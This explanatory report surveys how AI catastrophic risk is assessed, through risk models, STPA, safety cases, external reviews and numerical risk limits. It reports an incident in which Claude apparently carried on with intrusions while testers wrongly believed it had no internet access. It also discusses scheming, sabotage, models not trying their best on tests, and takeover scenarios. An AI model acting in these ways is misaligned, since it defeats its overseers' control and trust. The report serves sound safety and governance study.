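Such studies could also provide a partial check on the risk models. If novice hackers with AI complete one stage of an attack twice as often as those without it, analysts can compare that result with the increase the experts predicted. But analysts have no agreed way to validate an entire model of a catastrophe. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but AI risk models are meant to help prevent the catastrophes that would provide such records.

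Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and no such rise occurs, modelers should revise it. This argument is strong when applied to frequent crimes such as ransomware, but much weaker for an AI takeover, because years without one are compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

Workshop participants disagreed about using AI-simulated experts. They wanted an alternative to human experts, who are scarce and expensive, but some doubted the simulated ones were good enough. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because it uses an AI to estimate the danger from AI systems much like itself. As such systems become more aware of being used in evaluations, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect.

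Several participants thought that elaborate risk models could give a false impression of accuracy when the data behind them are poor. Participants were more supportive of building several simple models and comparing them. Suppose one model estimates yearly losses at $50 million and another at $500 million, but in both, stronger login security prevents more damage than staff training. A company that can afford only one of these measures could reasonably choose login security without knowing which estimate is right.

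### Why the tools suit misuse better than loss of control

Most of the people who build these tools work at AI governance organisations such as SaferAI, the Berkeley centre and Wisakanto's Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They borrow from professional risk analysis and have had help from specialists. People from the technology company Cisco and from RAND, for example, co-wrote the cyber study. Cyberattacks are a sensible subject because analysts can draw on real incidents and familiar methods of attack, and can count the losses in dollars.

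Loss of control has few of these advantages. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover it, but they have tested the method extensively only in cybersecurity. They also note that a baseline applies differently to loss of control, because people cannot lose control of an AI that does not exist. Jackson and colleagues add that loss of control has no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue and no historical cases.

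The basic formula does not fit AI takeover very well either. It multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the loss, which makes sense for crimes that people attempt repeatedly. An AI takeover might involve no human attacker and might happen only once. An analyst could count AI systems in use instead of attackers, but would then need the probability that one of them would try to take over. That probability depends on the AI's goals, which Baum left unresolved in his comparison.

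Researchers can still describe these scenarios without numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps step-by-step pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. These pathways can help people find places to intervene, as Barrett and Baum's tree did. Slow changes remain especially hard to quantify. Murray and colleagues say they do not claim their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe seems to belong in that group.

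### Risk modelling under the EU Code of Practice

These methods have some legal importance because developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to modelling systemic risks as well as estimating them. Chin reports that the code lists four such risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The quantitative tools are least developed for loss of control.

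The code defines risk modelling as a structured process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". This definition does not require a probability, so a developer could apparently satisfy it with a careful written account of how an AI might help someone carry out an attack. PRA for AI and the SaferAI method would go further by also rating the likelihood and severity of the pathways.

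Evidence of how far developers comply is only indirect. Jackson and colleagues examined companies' published safety frameworks and found that the cyber thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities. Most described what an AI model would have to be able to do but did not estimate the resulting harm. Meta's framework came closer to modelling a pathway to harm, because it linked each harmful outcome to a threat scenario and the abilities an AI would need. Six companies that had promised to publish a framework had not yet done so, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published one nor promised to.

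This does not show that anyone has broken the code. The companies made those promises separately from the code, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and some may have done risk modelling that they have not published. The code also does not define "state of the art", so a regulator would have trouble proving that a developer's methods fell short of it.

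## Why do system safety and assurance engineers object to how AI developers argue for safety?

System safety engineers criticise AI developers for examining the model alone. A language model does nothing until someone connects it to users, tools and other software, and these engineers expect many dangers to come from those connections. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice agree to describe how a model might lead to harm, but a system safety engineer would first ask what the description should cover besides the model. Some of these engineers also criticise probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because it concentrates on parts that fail.

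### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for this view for decades, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In her account, accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a system fail to keep it within safe limits. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a bad instruction, a missing warning, or an operator's false belief about what the machine is doing. Testing the parts one at a time therefore cannot show that the whole system is safe.

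One of her best-known cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The earlier Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors, but there it was only a nuisance because separate safety circuits protected patients. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software, so the error became lethal.

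The software safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a related reason to distrust fault trees for AI. Engineers can measure how often a type of pump wears out, but software fails when circumstances expose a mistake in its design, so its past failure rate means little once the circumstances change. Engineers normally deal with this by following strict design methods. Khlaaf points out, however, that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

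Her objection is strongest against failure rates borrowed from hardware. It has less force against Barrett and Baum's fault tree, which has no failure rates and includes events such as a wrong theory about an AI's goals. But their tree still starts from one accident the analysts chose in advance, and it cannot show people and AI continually reacting to each other.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for hazards of this kind. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a nurse checks each draft before sending it.

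The analysts first define the loss they want to prevent, which is avoidable harm to a patient. The hazards are conditions that could lead to that harm, such as a patient with urgent symptoms waiting too long, or a patient receiving wrong advice. The analysts then turn each hazard into a requirement, for example that a clinician must see every urgent message within an hour.

In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set the nurse's workload, the nurse approves or rewrites the AI's drafts, and the supplier updates the AI from time to time. Drawing the diagram often reveals gaps. For instance, it might show that nobody tells the supplier when a draft was wrong.

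The third step is to go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities:

| How an action can be unsafe | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The nurse does not call in a patient whose "indigestion" is a heart attack |
| Someone takes it when it causes a hazard | The nurse approves an adult dose for a child |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse reads Friday's urgent message on Monday |
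| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse stops following up while the patient is getting worse |

Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen, including causes that don't require a broken part. The nurse might believe that the AI flags every urgent message, which was true until the supplier's last update. Or managers might expect 60 replies an hour, which leaves a minute for each.

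Tests of the individual parts can mislead, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a dangerous error and an attentive nurse catches 95% of those errors, so that 0.1% of replies are dangerous. The supplier then improves the AI so that only 1% of drafts contain such an error, but the nurse now sees so few mistakes that she begins to skim and catches only 20% of them. Dangerous replies rise to 0.8%, eight times the earlier rate.

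STPA gives the clinic a list of requirements, such as a warning before every update and a regular check of messages that the AI classified as routine. It does not calculate the probability of an accident, and the clinic can act on many of the requirements without one. But the lists can become very long, and the method does not show which items matter most.

### STPA applied to AI

Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to AI that makes pictures from text in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They looked at how developers prepare the training data and combine the image model with other models in a product, and at how people use the result. They found hazards in the interactions between models, between the product and its users, and between development teams, which a test of the image model alone could not reveal. For example, one team might leave violent pictures in the training data because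 it expects another team's filter to block them, while the other team assumes the data are clean.

Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon later applied STPA to three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), ranging from a simple statistical model to generative AI. With only a few changes, the method helped them find hazards that accumulate from several small problems in different places, and connect each harm to someone able to reduce it. Dobbe had already argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because its safety also depends on the institutions that use and supervise it.

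People who favour the method produced these demonstrations. They show that STPA can find hazards outside the model, but not that companies using it have fewer accidents. The harms were mostly social and ethical, and far less severe than an AI catastrophe. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a case closer to frontier AI, a published scenario about a developer's use of its own AI. He reported that it identified causes that a less systematic search might miss.

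Leveson's account also fits the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The testers wrongly believed that Claude had no internet access, and nothing in the test environment alerted them. The intrusions involved both the faulty environment and Claude's willingness to carry on, so someone who examined only Claude's goals or only the network would have missed one of the two. Drawing an STPA diagram would have prompted the testers to ask how they would find out if they were wrong about the internet access.

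### Safe for what use?

Khlaaf's main objection is that developers try to assess general-purpose models without specifying what they will be used for. Engineers who work on self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a snowy city. Khlaaf wants a similar definition for other AI systems, covering the application, the users, the ways the system could cause harm and the people it could affect. A developer or customer would then assess the risk of each intended use separately. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle.

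Khlaaf also thinks AI researchers have confused safety with alignment, the attempt to match AI systems' goals to human values. To her, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could cause to others, including when it does exactly what its owner wants. A delivery drone may follow its instructions and still fall on a pedestrian. A developer who treats alignment as safety may stop looking for hazards once the system behaves as intended.

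This is a good argument that alignment is not enough for safety, but Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as part of safety, which is harder to defend. She defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to produce harm, and an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend would seem to qualify.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, connect the confusion over words to military policy. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used fear of existential risk and a supposed arms race with China to justify rapid adoption of AI by the armed forces. They say this has let the companies replace established safety requirements with looser ones of their own, which they call "safety revisionism". One of their examples is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose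 models for defence. It tested general capabilities, and its successor's purpose is rapid experimentation. By contrast, the US Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security weaknesses.

System safety and assurance engineers show convincingly that developers have changed the meaning of some terms. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, described using a safety case to set a target for how robust a model's safeguards must be. In other industries, a safety case shows that a system meets an existing target.

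They have weaker evidence that talk of catastrophe has lowered military standards. They cite US vice president JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" as a sign that people no longer associate "safety" with reliable equipment. But Vance was rejecting the warnings, which suggests that at least some officials want faster adoption in spite of them. Rivalry with China and the companies' commercial interests would also encourage faster adoption without any talk of extinction. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also want development to slow down.

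### Why developers look at capabilities

Developers can reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model may write advertisements, answer patients' messages and help a criminal plan a cyberattack, and no customer will list the cyberattack as an intended use. The developer is also the only one who can test the model before anyone else has it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, support this reply from within the tradition of risk management standards. They write that decision-makers must look beyond intended uses to reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations do not do so systematically.

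Ziosi and colleagues also explain why it is hard to draw a boundary around such a system. Some companies both build the model and sell services based on it, and customers may retrain it for new purposes and pass it on. This can leave some responsibilities unassigned.

But the risk from a model depends on more than its capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers' capability thresholds show that a harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, the safety researchers Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of Google DeepMind's concern about a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a biological threat. The harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and has the materials. Anyone who names a dangerous capability has usually already imagined a setting for it, and Habli and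 colleagues would like developers to state that setting openly.

Khlaaf's approach can therefore be combined with the developers'. Searching through a model's capabilities can uncover hazards that no customer would think of, and analyzing a particular use can show how serious those hazards are in that setting. Her comparison with aircraft is weakest for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot enforce any operating conditions.

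### How safety cases began

A safety case combines the results of such analyses in one argument. The usual definition, which Habli and colleagues take from a British defence standard, limits the claim of safety to one application in one setting.

Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and the railways after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a train collision at Clapham a year later. High-rise housing adopted them most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In each industry, the regulator sets goals and leaves it to the operator to show how it will meet them. This suits technologies that change faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

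The clinic's main claim might be that the AI assistant is acceptably safe for answering routine messages. The argument would be that a dangerous reply reaches a patient only if the AI makes an error and the nurse misses it, and that this is rare. The evidence would come from tests of the drafts and audits of the nurse's work. A reviewer would then look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. One is that the nurse may check less carefully as the AI improves. The clinic could respond by planting a few errors each month to see whether she finds them.

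Safety cases can also fail badly. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and the official review found that its safety case had become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they acknowledge this problem and accept that there is little firm evidence that safety cases work. Industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. Critics include Leveson, and one common complaint is that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find evidence that it is.

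### What AI researchers borrowed, and what they left out

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) listed sixteen arguments a developer might use and rated each on how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful AI. None got the top rating on all three. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

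A group at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases is done, has given the fullest response. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) welcome the interest, find the AI researchers' tests rigorous and accept that advanced AI brings new kinds of hazard. Their sample safety case covers a model that hides its true aims, as well as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In accepting these hazards, they are closer to the AI safety community than Khlaaf is.

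Their main criticism is that AI developers begin the safety argument too late. Clymer and colleagues focused on the decision to deploy a finished model, so their argument depends largely on tests of that model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, where engineers' confidence comes from careful decisions throughout the design as well as from tests. They argue that an AI safety case should likewise cover what went into the training data and how the developer trained the model, will monitor it in use, and will eventually retire it.

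The York researchers also say a systematic hazard analysis is missing. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether badly specified goals become a hazard only when the damage is that large, and who decides. They want developers to keep a log of hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others, and record which remaining risks someone has accepted. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to help with weapons, but may also lead it to flatter users. A named person would have to accept that side effect or pay for more work to reduce it.

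Some AI researchers also doubt the value of safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks they have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as the old complaint that safety cases become paper exercises. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. That is a reasonable ideal, but the Nimrod review shows that even an experienced industry can fall short of it.

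### How much confidence can tests give?

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have spent their careers on the assurance of critical computer systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence. A simple calculation shows why. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Suppose engineers tried to show this with 95% confidence by running a system for *n* hours without such a failure:

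(1 − 0.000000001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 340,000 years. Developers can run many copies of an AI model at once, and a million copies would finish in 125 days. But the result would hold only if the test conditions matched real use. The copies would also share the same flaws, so a flaw that the tests never triggered would go unnoticed in all of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to understand how a critical component works inside, which nobody can yet do fully for a large AI model. Alternatively, they propose trusting the AI less and surrounding it with simpler equipment that engineers do understand. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should have moved in the opposite direction. Their approach works well when a simple device can enforce a limit,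 such as a maximum speed for a robot arm. It is harder to apply to an AI that writes software or gives advice, because checking its work may take almost as much skill as doing it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases, Assurance 2.0, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Reviewers weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, and a model without the skill would fail 95% of the time. If a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, the result raises the probability that the skill is absent from 50% to 95%. If a model with the skill would fail half the time, perhaps because the test is poor or the model does not try its best, the probability rises only to 66%, and ten tests with the same weakness may raise it little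 further than one.

Putting numbers on a whole safety case is much harder. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model could not give serious help with cyberattacks. It found numerical confidence hard to justify, although trying to work it out helped improve the argument.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case published in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need a basic understanding of its own situation and the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people could. DeepMind said tests showed that the model lacked these abilities.

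Six reviewers, including Bloomfield, examined this case using Assurance 2.0. They spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their report, Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and listing some of the possible objections. (Stephen Barrett is not the Barrett who drew the fault tree with Baum.)

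The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The case did not define severe harm, so they defined it themselves as losses of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Gmail. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or had written it only as research.

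The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. They gave two counterexamples in which nobody at the company was hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

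The Knight Capital loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both incidents show that one approved change can do enormous damage before anyone stops it, and DeepMind had offered little evidence to the contrary. Because both were accidents, they do not show that deliberate sabotage would go unnoticed.

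The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They also wanted evidence about how DeepMind develops and supervises its models, because other safety-critical industries do not accept product tests alone. The reviewers described such gaps as typical of the field.

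### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has gone further in making such reports routine, promising similar ones for all its future models that advance the frontier. Its first, a pilot published in autumn 2025, concerned the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and set out nine pathways to catastrophic harm. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), a summary by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes the pilot as the first safety case from a leading developer to address the classic form of misalignment risk, though DeepMind's case arguably came earlier.

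The nine pathways address part of the assurance engineers' criticism, because they connect the model's abilities to ways harm could occur. Anthropic also examined a model that people were already using, which revealed constraints that earlier, hypothetical exercises had missed. But the report appeared months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model. Feakins and colleagues would want the argument to begin before training.

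Anthropic also asked for outside criticism. METR, the organisation that later studied the speed of Anthropic's research, reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was very low. It reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and in May it objected to Anthropic's argument about automated research. Assurance engineers want reviewers to make this kind of judgement, that a conclusion may be true even though the argument for it is too weak to rely on.

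METR's November 2026 review covered the corresponding section of a later report. In safety case terms, the review did not overturn Anthropic's main claim that catastrophic risk was low, but it left doubt about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning line.

DeepMind's reviewers, Stephen Barrett and colleagues, recommended that developers say when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible. METR's access to information that Anthropic kept from the public roughly follows this advice.

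The arrangement still differs from a safety case in an established industry. An oil company may not operate a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. If a METR review finds Anthropic's argument inadequate, Anthropic still decides whether to use or sell the model. METR also sees confidential evidence only because Anthropic allows it to.

A good report is also of limited use if decision-makers do not understand it. Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it. Companies work under time pressure, and AI can now write documents that look coherent whether or not a person has thought them through. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with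 it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

They illustrated their proposal with an invented robot manufacturer that wants a frontier AI model to write software for its products. The manufacturer knows where its robots will work and who will stand near them, but not how far it can trust the model. It would need the developer to provide a safety case for the model, which it could include in its own safety case for the robots. Stephen Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not currently provide safety cases to customers. The manufacturer would also have to plan for what to do if someone found a serious fault in the model after the robots had gone on sale, because switching off the model would not remove the code it had written from the robots.

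## How much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and who should decide?

Every safety case depends on someone deciding how much risk is acceptable. In nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry, regulators set and publish the limits. AI companies mostly decide for themselves, and few have stated a limit that an outsider could check.

### Three regions of risk

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into three regions. HSE will not normally accept risks in the top region, whatever the benefits. Risks in the bottom region are so small that HSE usually asks for little beyond good practice. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of their benefits, provided the operator keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

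HSE suggests these boundaries for one person's risk of death:

| Boundary | Risk of death per year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for members of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most British industries keep risks far below them. In the late 1990s, for example, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million each year.

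Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Suppose a better alarm would save half a life, on average, over a plant's remaining years. That benefit is worth £825,000, and an alarm that cost more would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the operator may have to spend several times as much. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit, or £8.25 million here.

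HSE combines fixed limits, cost-benefit analysis and good practice because each works badly alone. Fixed limits encourage planning for unrealistic worst cases, while cost-benefit analysis puts no ceiling on the risk to any one person. Requiring everyone to use the best technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

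A chemical plant might pose only a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still kill hundreds of them in a single accident. Regulators therefore also look at how often accidents could kill at least a given number of people. They usually require deadlier accidents to be rarer.

HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where many people lived close to large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its limit on that judgement, so the limit reflects a political decision as well as a calculation.

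Other governments have decided differently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British limits for transporting dangerous substances ruled out a yearly probability of such an accident above 1 in 10,000. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels ruled out a yearly probability above 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times as strict.

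In 1986, American nuclear regulators adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death that people living near a plant face from other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covered deaths from cancer. Regulators use these goals mainly to decide which safety requirements all plants need, and seldom to approve or reject a particular reactor.

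### Extending the British limit to the whole world

HSE's 50-death limit applies to major industrial sites, and HSE warned that it might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE never meant it for anything like an AI catastrophe, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

The guidance for chemical sites assumed that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident twice as deadly must be half as frequent. Multiplying deaths by frequency then always gives the same figure:

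50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

For an event that kills all 8 billion people, the permitted frequency would be:

0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125 per year

The extended limit is once in 800 billion years. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, these estimates come to about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600 a year, which are about 40 million and 300 million times the extended limit.

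Those multiples should not carry much weight. NASA would treat any calculated probability that small as fictitious, so nobody could show that a technology met the limit. In practice, the extended rule would ban anything that might conceivably end humanity.

Comparisons that require less extrapolation are more informative. The AI experts' estimate is above the British limit for an accident that kills only 50 people, while the superforecasters' estimate is below that limit but above the limit for an accident that kills about 200. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of death from AI is at least as high as the yearly risk of extinction. The AI experts' figure is about four times HSE's limit for a member of the public. The superforecasters' figure is about half that limit, which puts AI in the middle region, where developers would have to take every reasonably practicable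 precaution.

Both estimates rest on weak knowledge, but this helps the developers' case less than it might seem to. HSE tolerates a risk in the middle region only if someone has assessed it properly, using the best scientific evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice. A company that answered "nobody knows how large the risk is" would not meet that condition.

### What AI companies use instead

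Most leading developers use capability thresholds. They name an ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure but loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer inspection. Tests of a model's abilities are better evidence of danger, though still incomplete.

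SaferAI compared companies' safety frameworks with practice in other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company stated the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity, or documented how it had decided what to tolerate.

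A few companies did define the harm. OpenAI described severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But neither company made clear whether it would go ahead if the chance of such an event were one in 100, or only if it were one in a million.

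The scores are low partly because SaferAI measured companies against a risk management framework that some of its own staff helped write. The scores also reflect what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. The missing probabilities are harder to dismiss, because anyone can check the documents for them.

Some of those documents have since changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy matched levels of capability with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This gives people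 outside management some control over the process, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

### Measuring risk against a moving baseline

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. This makes sense for crimes such as hacking, which people already commit without AI. But companies choose different baselines, including the world without the model, their own previous model, and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each step looks small while the total danger grows. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, the last is 2.6 times as risky as the starting point.

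European transport regulators avoid this problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. By contrast, the versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that Stelling and colleagues examined allowed each company to judge its safeguards partly by competitors' practices. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Each company's contribution may be small, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

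### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of a stated harm, and then use it to set the capability thresholds that guide daily decisions. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain biological attack. Its analysts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through every step would add 1 in 1,000. The company would make that ability its capability threshold. Before releasing a model that has it, the company would require safeguards that stop at least 90% of the attacks.

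Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once a valuable model is ready. If limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons use the same unit, such as expected deaths, a company can compare these dangers and avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger one. A regulator that sets a limit can leave developers to find the cheapest way of meeting it.

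The main objection to numerical risk limits is that the estimates are unreliable, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder to bias the overall estimate. They conclude that, until the estimates improve, numerical limits should inform decisions but not determine them. Jackson and colleagues are trying to make such limits measurable with Bayesian networks.

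Somebody also has to decide what the limit covers. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. HSE's 50-death limit applies to a single site. If ten AI developers each stayed just below a limit of 1 in 10,000, the public could face a total risk of nearly 1 in 1,000.

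Benefits are also hard to account for. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by companies' revenues. That method would undervalue AI if its greatest benefit turned out to be scientific discoveries that everyone can use for free.

### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets a threshold for the harm a catastrophic risk could cause, but not for its probability. Jackson and colleagues describe the law as defining a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers of the most advanced models must assess such risks and publish how they manage them. They can face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what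 would count as a violation.

HSE's limit happens to start at almost the same number of deaths as SB 53's definition. But HSE uses the number to identify accidents it will not tolerate above a certain frequency, while SB 53 uses it to define which risks a developer must examine. A developer could estimate a one-in-ten chance of such an event each year without exceeding any limit in the definition. The legislature had a reasonable excuse for leaving out a probability, since nobody could have measured compliance with it. Publication at least gives outsiders something to criticise, and a later law could add a limit.

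### Should the loss of future generations count?

HSE's limits concern people alive when the accident happens. Some philosophers argue that the worst thing about human extinction is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Matheny used this argument in a 2007 article in *Risk Analysis*. One of the lower estimates of the number of future people is 10¹⁶, or ten million billion. On that figure, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today. Nick Bostrom has considered figures as high as 10⁵⁴, which would make almost any reduction in the risk outweigh saving a billion people today.

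Cremer and Kemp (2024), who study existential risk themselves, object in *Democratising Risk* that this reasoning builds contested values into what looks like a risk assessment. They trace the field's dominant approach to three beliefs: that more happy lives always make the world better, that humans should use technology to become something greater, and that the far future should often take priority over the present. Few people hold all three. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the first belief.

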